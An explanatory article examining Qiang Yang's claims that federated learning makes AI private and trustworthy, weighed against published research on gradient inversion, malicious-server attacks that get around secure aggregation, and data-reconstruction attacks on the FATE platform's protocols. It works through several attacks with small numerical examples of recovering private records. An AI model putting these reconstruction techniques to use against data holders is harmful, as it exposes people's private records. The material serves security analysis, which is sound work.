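# Criticisms of Qiang Yang's claim that federated learning makes AI trustworthy

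## What Yang claimed for federated learning

The computer scientist Qiang Yang has spent years promoting federated learning, a way for several organisations to train one machine-learning model together while each keeps its data to itself. Researchers at Google proposed the idea in 2016 for mobile phones. Yang and his colleagues at WeBank, an online bank in Shenzhen, extended it to banks, hospitals and other companies, and built an open-source platform for it called FATE (Federated AI Technology Enabler). They argued that federated learning would make AI private and responsible. Since then, security researchers have found ways to reconstruct private data from what participants exchange, break particular protocols and corrupt the shared model. Yang did not always make the same claim, so how far these findings undermine his position depends on which claim is being judged.

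Yang studied astrophysics at Peking University and received his doctorate in computer science from the University of Maryland in 1989. According to a biography on a website of the engineers' association IEEE, he was the founding director of Huawei's Noah's Ark research lab from 2012 to 2015, founded the AI company 4Paradigm, and was president from 2017 to 2019 of IJCAI, which runs one of the main international AI conferences. He made most of his statements about federated learning while he was WeBank's chief AI officer and a chair professor at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology. In April 2025 he moved to the Hong Kong Polytechnic University (PolyU), where he directs the AI academy and a Research Institute for Federated Learning, according to PolyU's *Prof. YANG Qiang*. He still held both posts in June 2026, according to PolyU's *Professor Yang Qiang Featured in Global Views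 Monthly Interview* (2026). PolyU's *Prof. Yang Qiang gave an in-depth presentation on federated learning* (2025) describes his keynote at a July 2025 workshop, which was about combining federated learning with large language models.

### Data that nobody may merge

*Federated Machine Learning* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2019) is the founding paper of Yang's programme, and PolyU (2025) reported that an international science congress honoured it in July 2025. The paper described the data of most industries as isolated islands. Machine learning usually improves with more data, but most organisations have only part of what they need. For example, an online shop has records of what a customer browses and buys, and her bank has records of what she can afford, but neither has both. Competition and paperwork keep such data apart, even between departments of one company, and the law often does too.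 The paper cited China's Cyber Security Law of 2017 and the European Union's data protection regulation, the GDPR, which took effect in May 2018.

They wrote that the law forbids merging data "in many situations". Yang went further in a WeBank press release of December 2019, Business Wire's *NuerIPS 2019*, saying that merging data directly will violate privacy regulations and that federated learning is a method of complying with them. That overstates the law, since the GDPR lets organisations combine personal data when they have a legal ground such as consent. Still, a bank and a shop that want a joint credit model usually cannot just send each other their customer tables.

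Yang and colleagues stated the goal as a comparison. Let $V_{SUM}$ be the accuracy of a model that someone trains on all the data in one place, and $V_{FED}$ the accuracy of the federated model. The owners should train together so that none exposes its data to the others, and so that

$$|V_{FED} - V_{SUM}| < \delta$$

for some small number δ. The definition therefore contains two demands, privacy and nearly undiminished accuracy, and they pull against each other.

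### One round of training

In horizontal federated learning the parties hold the same features about different people, like two regional banks with the same kind of records and different customers. Suppose the model has a single adjustable number, its weight. Party A trains on its 100 records and arrives at a weight of 2.0. Party B trains on its 300 records and arrives at 4.0. Each sends its result to a coordinator, here a server, which averages them in proportion to the number of records:

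$$\frac{100 \times 2.0 + 300 \times 4.0}{100 + 300} = \frac{1400}{400} = 3.5$$

The server sends 3.5 back, both parties continue training from there, and the cycle repeats until the model stops improving. A real model has millions of weights instead of one. The parties may also send gradients, which are lists of numbers that show how each weight should change to reduce the error on a batch of data.

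No record has left either bank, but the server has received 2.0 and 4.0. Each bank computed its number from private data, so the number contains some information about that data. An attacker with millions of such numbers can sometimes reconstruct the records, which is called gradient inversion.

Secure aggregation is a protocol that reveals only the sum to the server. A and B secretly agree on a number, called a mask, say 50. A sends 200 + 50 = 250, and B sends 1200 − 50 = 1150. When the server adds the two, the masks cancel, leaving 1400, which it divides by 400 as before to get 3.5. It never sees 200 or 1200. Real protocols draw the mask at random from an enormous range, since a mask as small as 50 would hide little. The masks hide the parties' numbers from the server, but not necessarily from each other. If A knows how many records B has, it can multiply 3.5 by 400 and subtract its own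 200 to recover B's 1200. With thousands of parties, the same subtraction would give A only the sum of all the others.

Homomorphic encryption serves a similar purpose. It lets the server compute sums or products on data while the data stays encrypted. For example, the server can add an encrypted 200 and an encrypted 1200 to get an encrypted 1400 without being able to decrypt any of the three numbers. The parties hold the key and decrypt the total.

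Neither method limits what the total itself gives away. For that there is differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much one person's data can change what a system releases. A randomised procedure $M$ satisfies it, with parameter ε, if for any two data sets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one person's records, and for any set $S$ of possible outputs,

$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon} \Pr[M(D') \in S].$$

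With ε = 0.1 the factor $e^{\varepsilon}$ is about 1.105, so one person's presence can raise the probability of any result by at most about a tenth. The usual way to achieve this is to add noise, which reduces accuracy.

Vertical federated learning is for parties that hold different features about the same people, like the bank and the shop. They first find their common customers by comparing encrypted identifiers. In Yang and colleagues' linear example, party A computes a partial score $u_A$ for each customer from its features, party B computes $u_B$ from its own, and only B knows the true answer $y$. Both need the error, $u_A + u_B - y$, to improve their weights, but neither may see the other's part of it. So a coordinator issues a public encryption key, and the parties exchange encrypted partial results. Each party computes its encrypted gradient and adds a random mask. The coordinator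 decrypts the masked gradients and returns them, and each party removes its mask. At the end, A has weights only for A's features and B only for B's, so they must also cooperate on every prediction.

### Which attacker

Whether any of this counts as secure depends on the kind of attacker assumed. An honest-but-curious (or semi-honest) attacker follows the protocol but tries to learn others' data from what it receives. A malicious attacker breaks the protocol by sending false inputs or by altering and replaying messages.

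For horizontal federated learning, Yang and colleagues assumed honest participants and an honest-but-curious server. For vertical federated learning, they assumed that the two participants, A and B, are curious about each other but follow the rules, and that the coordinator is honest and colludes with neither. They suggested a government authority or a secure computing node as the coordinator. They acknowledged that A could cheat by submitting a single non-zero input, which would reveal B's partial score for one customer. They answered that A still could not learn B's features or weights. They added that the fake input would distort the next iteration and alert B, who would stop, but their answer is fair only if B notices the distortion.

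### What the texts promise

*Federated Learning for Privacy-Preserving AI*, a 2020 viewpoint by Cheng, Liu, Chen and Yang in *Communications of the ACM*, contains the boldest statement. They define federated learning by five features: two or more parties want to build a model jointly; each has data to train on; the data stays with its holder; parts of the model may pass between parties under encryption, "such that any party cannot reverse-engineer the data of other parties"; and the resulting model performs about as well as one trained on pooled data. They predict that federated learning "will become the foundation of next-generation ML" and meet society's needs for responsible AI.

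The clause about reverse-engineering is odd in a definition because, read strictly, it means nobody could ever show that federated learning leaks data. Someone who rebuilt a participant's data would only have shown that the system they attacked was not federated learning. This doesn't help a hospital choosing software, which has to know whether a particular product meets the definition. The clause makes more sense as a design requirement, which leaves the question of which systems satisfy it, against which attackers, and with what trade-offs.

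In later theoretical work, Yang was open about the trade-offs. Zhang, Gu and colleagues (2022), with Yang as corresponding author, studied the horizontal case with honest-but-curious attackers in *No free lunch theorem for security and utility in federated learning*. They proved that a weighted sum of privacy loss and utility loss always exceeds some positive constant, which depends on the problem. The two losses therefore cannot both be zero, so a system that hides every party's data perfectly must lose some accuracy. The viewpoint requires only a good approximation in accuracy, which leaves room for some loss. A follow-up, *Trading Off Privacy, Utility and Efficiency in Federated Learning* (2022), added computing efficiency to the analysis and concluded that in certain scenarios it is unrealistic to expect negligible losses in all three at once.

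The *Communications of the ACM* viewpoint ends with a list of practical challenges: slow connections, very large numbers of participants, data that differ too much between parties, and weak incentives to take part. The list omits attacks, although Yang and two co-authors had surveyed the attacks then known in March of the same year, in *Threats to Federated Learning* (Lyu, Yu and Yang, 2020). The survey warned that federated learning "may not always provide sufficient privacy guarantees", because the updates can reveal sensitive information to the server or to a third party. It also covered poisoning, the corruption of a model through bad data or bad updates.

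In his July 2020 lecture *Three New Laws of AI*, Yang (2020) borrowed the form of Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics to ask that AI protect users' privacy, be secure against malicious attack, and explain itself to humans. He placed federated learning under privacy only. Under security he covered poisoning, planted backdoors, inputs that fool a trained model, and the recovery of training images from gradients. He said that homomorphic encryption and related methods protect strongly and do not reduce accuracy but compute slowly, while differential privacy needs little computation but may weaken both privacy and performance. To show progress on speed, he cited BatchCrypt, a method implemented in FATE that made encrypted training 23 to 93 times faster.

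A year later, Yang's tone was again closer to that of the viewpoint. The overview article *Toward Responsible AI* (Yang, 2021) credited federated learning with "high security and privacy guarantees" and presented it as a new paradigm for building responsible AI ecosystems. The abstract does not specify which attackers the guarantees protect against.

### Three readings of the claim

Yang never held that keeping data local is enough by itself, though some of his phrases invite that reading. The 2020 lecture has the slogans "Move models, instead of data" and "Data usable, but invisible", and in a passage on retail in a 2019 paper, Yang and colleagues wrote that federated learning "fully protects data privacy and data security". A few pages earlier in the same paper, however, they noted that the pioneering systems, which exchanged bare parameter updates, came with no security guarantee, and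 that leaked gradients may reveal important information about the data. In their outline of horizontal training, the participants mask their gradients before sending anything. In *Trustworthy Federated Learning*, a set of lecture slides, Yang (2022) asked whether gradient information is safe to share and answered with homomorphic encryption.

A more demanding reading is that federated learning protects data when encryption or a similar method covers what the parties exchange. This is the claim Yang actually defended, and his technical papers attach conditions to it. Yang and colleagues wrote that their horizontal design was proven to protect against a semi-honest server if the aggregation runs under encryption or secure multi-party computation (joint calculation in which each party sees only its own input and the output), but conceded in the next sentence that a malicious participant might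 still attack it. Zhang and colleagues included clearly defined threat models and guarantees in their definition of secure federated learning. Yang tends to omit these conditions when he addresses a wider audience, and neither the viewpoint nor the press release mentions them.

On the most modest reading, Yang claimed that federated learning is one of several components of trustworthy AI. The three laws and his 2022 slides directly support this reading. In the slides, he listed privacy, model protection, model ownership rights, explainability and open source as parts of trustworthy federated learning, and named backdoors and data leakage as open challenges. In a talk at the University of Macau, he said that improving the safety, reliability and efficiency of federated learning was a concern for both industry and academia. The word "foundation" in the viewpoint is a somewhat stronger claim,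 since other things rest on a foundation, but it does not mean that privacy is all of responsible AI.

Few critics name Yang. Most write about federated learning in general. *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (2025), for example, surveys more than 200 papers on attacks and defences and finds that the technique improves privacy by design but remains vulnerable to various threats. Such results count against Yang's claim only where he relied on the mechanism that was attacked. The best-known attack, from 2019, rebuilt training images from gradients shared without protection. Yang and his co-authors had said in February of that year that this kind of sharing carried no guarantee.

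## Training data rebuilt from shared gradients

A gradient can reveal training data because the data is a factor in it. The simplest case is a single linear unit, which multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results, and adds a constant called the bias. During training the unit receives an error signal, a number that shows how the error would change if the unit's output rose. The gradient for each weight is the error signal times the input, and the gradient for the bias is the error signal itself. Suppose a bank trains on one record, (3, 5), and the error signal is 0.2. It shares weight gradients of (0.6, 1.0) and a bias gradient of 0.2. Whoever receives them can divide:

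$$\left(\frac{0.6}{0.2}, \frac{1.0}{0.2}\right) = (3, 5)$$

Banks normally train on batches of records and sum the records' gradients. A second record, (1, 2), with an error signal of −0.1 contributes (−0.1, −0.2) and −0.1. The totals are then (0.5, 0.8) and 0.1, and the same division gives (5, 8), which matches neither record.

Mixing records in a batch does not always protect them. Many networks use units that output zero whenever their weighted sum is negative, and a record that leaves a unit at zero adds nothing to that unit's gradients. If only one record in the batch activates a unit, that unit's gradients contain that record alone, and division can again recover it. In *When the Curious Abandon Honesty*, Boenisch, Dziedzic and colleagues (2021) measured how often this happens by accident. With batches of 100 records, a first layer of 1,000 units and random starting weights, a server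 that only read the gradients could exactly recover about 6% of the handwritten digits in MNIST and between 20% and 26% of the photographs in CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. On MNIST, the share rose from about 5% to 17% during training.

### Searching for data that fits

Division needs a suitable layer, and many image networks begin with layers where it fails. Zhu, Liu and Han (2019), in *Deep Leakage from Gradients*, replaced it with a search. The attacker knows the model $F$, its weights $W$ and the gradient $\nabla W$ that a participant shared. It invents a random input $x'$ and label $y'$, computes the gradient that they would have produced, and adjusts both to shrink the gap:

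$$\min_{x',\,y'} \left\| \frac{\partial \ell(F(x',W),y')}{\partial W} - \nabla W \right\|^2$$

Here ℓ is the training error. Unlike ordinary training, which adjusts the weights to fit the data, this attack keeps the weights fixed and adjusts a guess at the data until its gradient matches the shared one. In the bank's case, a guess of (2, 4) with an error signal of 0.3 would give (0.6, 1.2) and 0.3, a squared gap of 0.05. Only (3, 5) with a signal of 0.2 reduces the gap to zero.

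The attack recovered digits, house numbers, small photographs and faces almost pixel for pixel. Zhu and colleagues also tested it on the language model BERT, using three sentences from a conference web page. After 30 steps, it had recovered nearly all of the sentences' wording.

The conditions favoured the attacker. The method worked only for batches of up to eight records and images of up to 64 × 64 pixels. Zhu and colleagues used untrained weights and altered the image network to make it smooth enough for the search. Zhao, Mopuri and Bilen (2020), in *iDLG*, found that the search often failed to converge or to find the right label. They also showed that the label can be found without a search. For a single record, the error signal for each possible label is the model's predicted probability, minus 1 if that label is correct. If the probabilities are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and the second label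 is correct, the signals are 0.7, −0.8 and 0.1, so the negative signal identifies the second label as the correct one.

Zhu and colleagues then tested simple defences on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes:

| Change to the gradients | Model accuracy | Stops the attack? |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.3% | No |
| Gaussian noise, variance 0.0001 | 75.6% | No |
| Gaussian noise, variance 0.001 | 73.3% | No |
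| Gaussian noise, variance 0.01 | 45.3% | Yes |
| Rounding to 16 bits | 76.1% | No |
| Rounding to 8 bits | 53.7% | Yes |

"Deep Leakage from Gradients" had more success with pruning, which sets the smallest gradients to zero. Pruning more than about 20% of them made the recovered images unrecognisable, and earlier work had pruned over 99% without losing accuracy. These results fit badly with the paper's conclusion that only defences that start to reduce accuracy can stop the leak.

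### A server that cheats

All of this assumes that the server follows the protocol, as Yang and colleagues did for horizontal federated learning. But the server normally chooses the model and sends out its weights every round. Boenisch and colleagues showed that a malicious server can set the first layer's weights so that most records leave any given unit at zero. Far more units then respond to exactly one record, and the server recovers those records by division. With batches of 100, recovery on ImageNet rose from about 22% to 46%, and to 58% with a larger first layer. For film reviews it rose from 25% to 65%, so text is exposed too. The manipulated weights for ImageNet looked much like ordinary random ones. Division took milliseconds, whereas an earlier search method needed about an hour for a single small photograph.

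In the same experiments, when Boenisch and colleagues averaged the gradients of 20 MNIST batches before trying to extract data, recovery fell from 54% to 2%. So a cheating server has to see each participant's update before averaging, which secure aggregation is meant to prevent.

*Eluding Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning via Model Inconsistency* (Pasquini, Francati and Ateniese, 2021) describes how a server can get around secure aggregation. The server sends the real model to one target and a sabotaged version to everyone else. The sabotaged version produces gradients of zero whatever data the others hold. The masks still cancel and the protocol still reveals only the sum, but that sum is the target's own update. The attack works regardless of the number of participants or the quality of the cryptography, because the server tampers with the inputs without breaking the protocol. In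 a subtler variant, the server manipulates only a few of the model's parameters to learn whether the target's batch contains something in particular.

The 2025 survey *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* recommends that participants check that they all received the same model. This would block attacks in which the server sends them different models, but a server could still send everyone the same harmful weights and try to recover data from the summed gradients. Homomorphic encryption gives stronger protection if only the participants hold the key, because the server then cannot read the sum either, but it fails if one participant gives the server the key.

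The security proof that Yang and colleagues cited covers only an honest-but-curious server, so these attacks do not refute it. But they show how much depends on that assumption. A hospital that joins such a project has to trust the server's operator or find a way to check what the server sends.

### WeBank's defence

Yang responded to deep leakage in his July 2020 lecture, saying that WeBank researchers had shown in theory how to "completely defend against Deep Leakage Attacks" without reducing the model's accuracy. He cited *Rethinking Privacy Preserving Deep Learning* (Fan, Ng and colleagues, 2020), which he had co-written.

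Their method, the Secret Polarization Network, gives the model two outputs on top of the same shared layers. One predicts the label. The other learns to produce a string of +1s and −1s chosen at random for each class, and the participant never shares that output's weights. The gradient for the shared layers is therefore the sum of an ordinary part and a secret part. An attacker without the secret weights cannot compute the secret part, so it acts like noise. Unlike random noise, it also helps training, because learning to distinguish the strings helps the model distinguish the classes.

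For the theory, Fan and colleagues treated reconstruction as division on a larger scale. The attacker solves $Bx = W$, where $x$ is the record, $B$ contains the bias gradients and $W$ now stands for the weight gradients. Protection changes these by $E_B$ and $E_W$. They proved that if

$$\|B^{-1}E_B\| < 1$$

then the relative error in the attacker's reconstruction is at most

$$\frac{\kappa(B)}{1-\|B^{-1}E_B\|}\left(\frac{\|E_B\|}{\|B\|}+\frac{\|E_W\|}{\|W\|}\right),$$

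where κ(B) measures how strongly the equations magnify small errors. This is a ceiling on the attacker's error, so it shows when an attack gets close. A defence needs the converse, that the attack must fail when the condition does not hold. For that, Fan and colleagues offered only a remark that the condition is necessary for the search to converge.

The bank's single record shows that the converse is false, because the record can be recovered even when the condition fails. If the secret output adds 0.3 to the error signal of 0.2, the change is 1.5 times the original signal, so the condition fails. The secret signal still passes through the same unit and multiplies the same input, so the bank now shares weight gradients of 0.5 × (3, 5) = (1.5, 2.5) and a bias gradient of 0.5. Dividing the weight gradients by the bias gradient gives exactly (3, 5). The secret output therefore does not protect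 a single record when the first layer is of this kind.

The experiments are better evidence than the proof. Fan and colleagues assumed an honest-but-curious participant and ran the original deep leakage attack, with an improved starting guess, on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 in batches of 1, 4 and 8. They multiplied the model's accuracy by the attacker's error and averaged the result over several strengths of protection, so higher scores are better. For single CIFAR-10 images, their method scored 0.69, compared with 0.57 for adding noise and 0.55 and 0.57 for sharing only 5% and 30% of the gradients. Accuracy held steady even when the secret part was larger than the ordinary part, while random noise of that size reduced it by more than 20% on CIFAR-10. Against an attacker who wanted only the label of a single image, their method scored 0.24, which suggests that many labels still leaked.

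The method resisted one known attack on small images without reducing accuracy. That was a useful result in 2020, but it is much less than a complete defence, and Fan and colleagues did not test the method against a malicious server.

### What the no-free-lunch theorem rules out

The no-free-lunch theorem that Yang and his co-authors proved two years later seems to say the opposite. Zhang and colleagues defined privacy leakage, $\epsilon_p$, as how far an attacker's beliefs about the data move when it sees the protected updates. Utility loss, $\epsilon_u$, is how much worse the model performs because of the protection. They proved that

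$$\epsilon_p + C_2\,\epsilon_u \ge C_1.$$

$C_1$ is how far the attacker's beliefs would move if the updates were unprotected, and $C_2$ is the conversion rate between leakage and utility loss, which depends on the data, the model and the protection. For example, if $C_1$ were 0.5 and $C_2$ were 2, cutting leakage to 0.1 would reduce utility by at least 0.2.

The proof relies on the triangle inequality, the rule that a detour is never shorter than the direct route. To bring the attacker's beliefs back towards where they started, the protection has to change the distribution of the updates by a certain amount. To link that change to lost accuracy, Zhang and colleagues also assumed that, for some margin Δ > 0, the probability that the protected model comes within Δ of the best possible performance is at most half the total variation distance between the protected and unprotected models. That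 distance is never more than 1, so the protected model must fall short at least half the time. The assumption therefore rules out protections that change the model without making it worse.

For Gaussian noise of variance σ² added by each of $K$ participants, where the unprotected parameters have variances $\sigma_i^2$, they derived

$$\epsilon_p \ge C_1 - \frac{C_3}{K}N, \qquad \epsilon_u \le C_4 N, \qquad N = \min\left\{1,\ \sigma^2\sqrt{\sum_i \frac{1}{\sigma_i^4}}\right\}.$$

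Without noise, $N$ is zero, no accuracy is lost, and leakage is at least $C_1$. More noise lowers the minimum leakage and raises the maximum loss of accuracy. A hospital would want a maximum for leakage, which this bound does not provide.

The result for encryption looks strange at first. If the server lacks the key, leakage is zero and utility loss is at least $C_1/C_2$. If the server has the key, utility loss is zero and leakage is at least $C_1$. But homomorphic encryption does not make the participants' model worse, since they decrypt it and use it. The loss appears because Zhang and colleagues judged utility at the server, which without the key has only a scrambled model. In *Trading Off Privacy, Utility and Efficiency in Federated Learning*, the follow-up, they judged utility with each participant holding its own key. They also added efficiency reduction, $\epsilon_e$, the extra communication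 or computing that protection requires, and proved that

$$\epsilon_p + C_x\,\epsilon_e \ge C_1$$

when protected updates usually cost more to send than unprotected ones. This is a more natural account of encryption, whose price is mostly time and bandwidth.

Strictly, the theorem does not contradict Yang's 2020 statement. An attacker can learn something from an update and still fail to rebuild a picture, so a defense can defeat deep leakage without preventing all leakage. And if the secret output leaves accuracy intact, it may fall outside the theorem's main assumption. The two conflict only if "completely defend" means that nothing leaks and the theorem's assumptions hold. Yang's slide suggested that reading of the phrase, since its illustration labeled one end of a scale "Perfect Privacy". The stronger objection to the 2020 statement is that its own proof does not support it.

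### Sums and noise

In the kind of two-company partnership that Yang had in mind, secure aggregation protects little, because each company can subtract its own share from the sum, and what remains can be enough to rebuild a record. Suppose a bank with the record (3, 5) trains with another bank that has the record (1, 2). Secure aggregation reveals only the totals, (0.5, 0.8) and 0.1. The first bank subtracts its own (0.6, 1.0) and 0.2, which leaves (−0.1, −0.2) and −0.1. It then divides (−0.1, −0.2) by −0.1 and gets the other bank's record, (1, 2), without breaking any rules. This is far harder with many participants, but summing alone still doesn't guarantee any one person's privacy.

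Differential privacy does give such a guarantee. The 2020 viewpoint in *Communications of the ACM* described it as adding noise to data that is then sent elsewhere, but federated learning normally leaves the records where they are. The system limits how much any one person can contribute to an update and adds noise to the update or to the sum of many updates. If noise changed the first bank's gradients from (0.6, 1.0) and 0.2 to (0.9, 0.6) and 0.1, division would give (9, 6) instead of (3, 5).

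Yang told his 2020 audience that deep leakage works against models protected by differential privacy. Zhu and colleagues had tested types of noise that differential privacy uses, but reported the size of the noise rather than a privacy guarantee. Their result shows a little noise is not enough. A strong differential privacy guarantee limits what any attacker can learn about one person, even with methods nobody has invented yet.

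The protection also depends on who adds the noise. If the server does, a malicious server can read the updates first. Participants can add the noise themselves, but if each adds enough to protect itself alone, the model becomes much less accurate. Large systems can combine the methods, with each phone adding a small share of the noise and secure aggregation revealing only the noisy sum. Two hospitals training a model together are too few to divide the noise this way.

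### Google moves the data

Google has since changed where the training happens. It announced a new system on 2 October 2026 in *Toward provably private learning from federated data*, and Daly, Xiao and colleagues (2026) described it in a paper of the same title. In the new system, phones encrypt the training data itself and upload it, instead of computing gradients and sending those as they did in Google's earlier system.

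The server processes the data inside trusted execution environments, protected areas of a processor that keep data hidden from the machine's operator and can prove which program they are running. Before uploading, a phone checks that a public log lists the programs allowed to use its data. A key service, which also runs in protected hardware, gives the decryption key only to those programs. The programs train the model and release results with differential privacy. Outsiders can read the code and check that it adds the noise Google promises. In the earlier system, they could not verify what ran on the server.

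Having all the data at hand also reduced the noise needed for the same level of privacy. After 5,000 rounds of training, the old system would have needed a noise setting of 9.54, and the new one needed 5.16. The old system had to take whichever phones were available, and one phone could contribute up to eight times, while the new one could spread contributions evenly, with at most three per phone. In a live test on Google's Android keyboard, with 3.5 million devices in each group, a model trained this way used a third of the existing model's privacy budget (0.215 against 0.641, where lower means stronger protection). Training took three weeks instead of two months, and typing speed did not change noticeably.

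Yang's 2020 viewpoint defines federated learning as keeping data with its holder, so Google's new system does not qualify. Google had redefined the term in 2024 around people's control over their data, including which programs may use it and how anonymous the results are. If the system works as described, people can have stronger privacy after their data leaves the phone than they had while it stayed there, because the system limits what anyone can compute from the data and release. Yang's slogan "Data usable, but invisible" fits this system well, but his other slogan, "Move models, instead of data", describes the opposite of what it does.

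Using trusted execution environments means trusting the hardware. Daly and colleagues acknowledge that current ones have known security limitations, and so far they have trained only models of up to 10 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. Zhang and colleagues left secure hardware out of their 2022 analysis because it requires sending private data to a trusted third party. An attacker who broke into the protected hardware could read the training data directly, without reconstructing it from gradients.

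## Attacks on the protocols of Yang's own platform

With FATE, critics could test specific protocols as well as general claims. Its developers published the code in February 2019 and donated the project to the Linux Foundation that June, according to FATE's *An Industrial Grade Federated Learning Framework*. Liu, Fan and colleagues presented the platform as industrial-grade in *FATE* (2021), a paper with Yang as corresponding author. In FATE's vertical protocols, the companies exchange encrypted numbers, so an eavesdropper cannot read the gradients directly. But someone has to decrypt the results for training to continue, and most of the attacks on FATE start from the decrypted results.

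### Regression with a coordinator

Suppose a bank wants to use an online shop's data about the bank's customers to help predict which of them will fall behind on a loan. The bank holds the labels, which are 1 for a customer who fell behind and 0 for one who did not. Only the coordinator, which FATE calls the arbiter, holds the private decryption key.

In each round, the shop sends the bank an encrypted partial score for every customer in the batch. If the shop's score for one customer is 0.5, the bank's is 0.9 and the label is 1, the bank adds the two scores and subtracts the label without decrypting the shop's score. This gives an encrypted residual of 0.4, the error in the joint prediction. The bank shares the encrypted residuals with the shop, and each company multiplies them by its own features and sums the results to get its gradient. The coordinator decrypts only the gradients, so neither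 company sees a residual.

The case above is linear regression. Logistic regression, which predicts probabilities, uses a curve that sums and products cannot reproduce exactly, so the protocol approximates it.

In the 2019 design by Yang and colleagues, each company masked its gradient before the coordinator decrypted it. *Practical Privacy Attacks on Vertical Federated Learning* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) and *Privacy Threats Analysis to Secure Federated Learning* (Li, Bao and colleagues, 2021) describe FATE's procedure without this mask, so that the coordinator sees the gradients themselves. Five of the seven people who wrote the first paper worked at the Chinese financial technology company Ant Group, and the other two at Fudan and Zhejiang universities. The second paper came mainly from Shanghai Jiao Tong University, with two co-authors from Ant Group and some funding from an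 Ant Group research fund.

### A coordinator that helps the bank

Weng and colleagues attacked FATE's default logistic regression. In their scenario, the bank follows the training protocol correctly, but the coordinator secretly helps it. The coordinator gives the bank the private key, so the bank can decrypt the shop's partial scores. The coordinator also shares the shop's gradients, which show how the shop's weights change. Since a partial score is the shop's weights multiplied by a customer's features, each change in the score gives the bank an equation about those features.

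Suppose the shop has two features, $x_1$ and $x_2$. In one round its weights rise by 0.1 and 0.1, and a customer's score rises by 0.8. In another they rise by 0.1 and 0.2, and the score rises by 1.3:

$$0.1x_1 + 0.1x_2 = 0.8, \qquad 0.1x_1 + 0.2x_2 = 1.3$$

The only solution is (3, 5), the customer's record. If the shop held ten features for each customer, ten independent equations would expose them, and training usually runs for many more than ten rounds.

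Weng and colleagues checked whether the attacker would collect enough independent equations in 100 passes through the data. On Credit, a dataset of 30,000 bank customers, the attacker held 13 features and the victim held 10. On Vehicle, which describes 946 silhouettes, each held nine. On both datasets, the attacker could recover all of the victim's training data if the batches had fewer than 500 records and the learning rate (the size of each training step) was above 0.02. The attack failed on Breast, a set of 699 cancer records, and Weng and colleagues attributed this to its many features and few records. They suggested larger batches and a lower learning rate as a defence, which make training slower and use more bandwidth.

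Yang and colleagues had assumed an honest coordinator that colludes with neither company, so the attack does not refute their security argument. Weng and colleagues objected to that assumption. They wrote that trusted third parties are hard to find and that one of the participants usually runs the coordinator for convenience. If the bank runs it, the bank already has the private key and does not need to collude with anyone. The masks in the 2019 design would have helped here, because they hide the shop's gradients from the coordinator, and the bank needs those gradients for its equations.

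### An honest coordinator

Li and colleagues showed that the bank can learn a good deal without corrupting anyone. It uses only its own decrypted gradient, which it has to see in order to train. Suppose the bank holds three features for a batch of two customers, with rows (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1). If the hidden residuals are $r_1$ and $r_2$, its gradient is

$$r_1(1,0,1) + r_2(0,1,1) = (r_1,\ r_2,\ r_1+r_2).$$

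The coordinator returns (0.4, −0.2, 0.2), so the residuals are 0.4 and −0.2. For the first customer, the bank subtracts its own score of 0.9 from the residual and adds back the label of 1, which gives the partial score that the shop had encrypted: 0.4 − 0.9 + 1 = 0.5.

Yang and colleagues had expected that a participant that cheated to learn one partial score would reveal itself by distorting the training. In Li and colleagues' attack, the bank learns the scores of the whole batch from ordinary training, so nothing reveals the attack.

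The bank needs at least as many features as there are customers in the batch. If it has too few, it can add columns of small random numbers, which barely affected training in a test on breast cancer data. Even so, the attack suits small batches, and the vertical tests used between 2 and 76 records. *Federated Logistic Regression*, part of FATE's version 1.11 documentation, lists the whole dataset as the default batch. With that default and 30,000 shared customers, the bank would need at least 30,000 columns.

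A partial score also reveals much less than a purchase history. The bank can learn more by watching how the scores change over several rounds on the same batch. The changes reveal the products of the customers' records, found by multiplying two records feature by feature and adding up the results. But different records can have the same products. The records (3, 4) and (0, 5) give 25 and 25 when each is multiplied by itself and 20 when they are multiplied together, and so do (5, 0) and (4, 3).

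The bank can narrow the possibilities once the model is in use, because the shop then sends its partial scores unencrypted. By requesting predictions for made-up customers, the bank can work out the shop's weights. If they are (1, 0) and the first customer's score is 3, that customer cannot be (5, 0), whose score would be 5. Even then, if the shop has $n$ features, the bank must already know

$$\frac{(n-1)(n-2)}{2}$$

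of the values it wants to steal. With two features it needs none. With ten features and 20 customers it needs 36 of 200 values, or 18%. In a test on housing data, with 52 features and 55 records, the attacker had to know 45% in advance. Li and colleagues' phrase "very limited information" hardly fits that case. The attack also assumes that the bank can choose the shop's feature values in its requests, whereas a real shop would probably look them up in its own records. The leak of partial scores is therefore well supported for small batches, but the theft of complete records depends on much more. When Li and colleagues let the coordinator collude, they recovered all the data in every test, which agrees with Weng and colleagues' result.

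Labels can leak to the shop too. *Is Vertical Logistic Regression Privacy-Preserving?* (2022) proves that if the bank contributes labels but no features, the shop can determine the labels of any batch from its own gradient. Suppose the shop has one feature, with values 3 and 5 for two customers. It knows the model's predictions, so it can work out $3y_1 + 5y_2$ from the gradient. A result of 5 means only the second customer fell behind.

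### SecureBoost

Cheng, Fan, Yang and colleagues (2019) adapted boosted decision trees to vertical federated learning in *SecureBoost*, which needs no outside coordinator. A decision tree sorts customers by questions such as whether they spend more than a certain amount per month. Boosting adds trees one at a time, each correcting the errors of the trees before it.

The bank holds the labels and also the private key. For each customer it computes $g$, the current prediction minus the label, and $h$, which measures how quickly $g$ changes as the prediction moves. If every prediction starts at 0.5, $g$ is −0.5 for a customer who fell behind and 0.5 for one who did not, so the bank has to encrypt it. The shop sorts the customers into bins by each of its features, adds up the encrypted values in each bin and returns the totals. The bank decrypts them and can then give any group of customers a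 score:

$$S = \frac{G^2}{H+\lambda}$$

Here $G$ and $H$ are the group's totals of $g$ and $h$, and λ is a constant that reduces the effect of small groups. The value of a split is the sum of the scores of its two sides, minus the score of the undivided group. For example, suppose two of four customers fell behind, with $h$ = 0.25 for each customer and λ = 0. A split that puts both late payers on one side has a value of 4, and a split with one on each side has a value of 0. If the best split uses one of the shop's features, the shop tells the bank which customers go left but not the question that divides them.

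The abstract states that SecureBoost "reveals no information of each private data provider", but the paper's security discussion acknowledges that "there is some leakage". The bank learns the totals and which customers fall on each side of a split. The shop learns which customers end up in the same leaf (an endpoint of a tree), and these customers often have the same label.

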